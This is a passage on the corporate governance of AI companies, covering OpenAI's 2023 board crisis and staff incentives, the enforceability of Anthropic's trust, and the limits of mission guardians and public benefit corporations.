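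OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power and had offered them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. While he was out, a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at about $80 billion, was in doubt. The article presents its explanation as speculative, and employees may simply have thought the board was wrong. Still, the episode is a reason for caution about relying on staff to keep a company honest. OpenAI's employees had a great deal to lose from a board that slowed the company down, unlike the Google employees who protested against Project Maven, which offered them little personal gain.

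Anthropic's trust also has a weakness in who can enforce it. According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company and large, long-standing groups of its shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. They might well sue trustees who hurt profits, but they have little reason to sue trustees who let the company do something dangerous and profitable.

Stronger guardians would not necessarily help. In an abstract on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard point out that only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule its investors. They think those guardians harmed both the investors and the mission. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation, a more ordinary structure whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. In a lecture on the change, Gadinis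 (2026) observes that such legal forms give directors more freedom to put the mission first but do not guarantee that they will.
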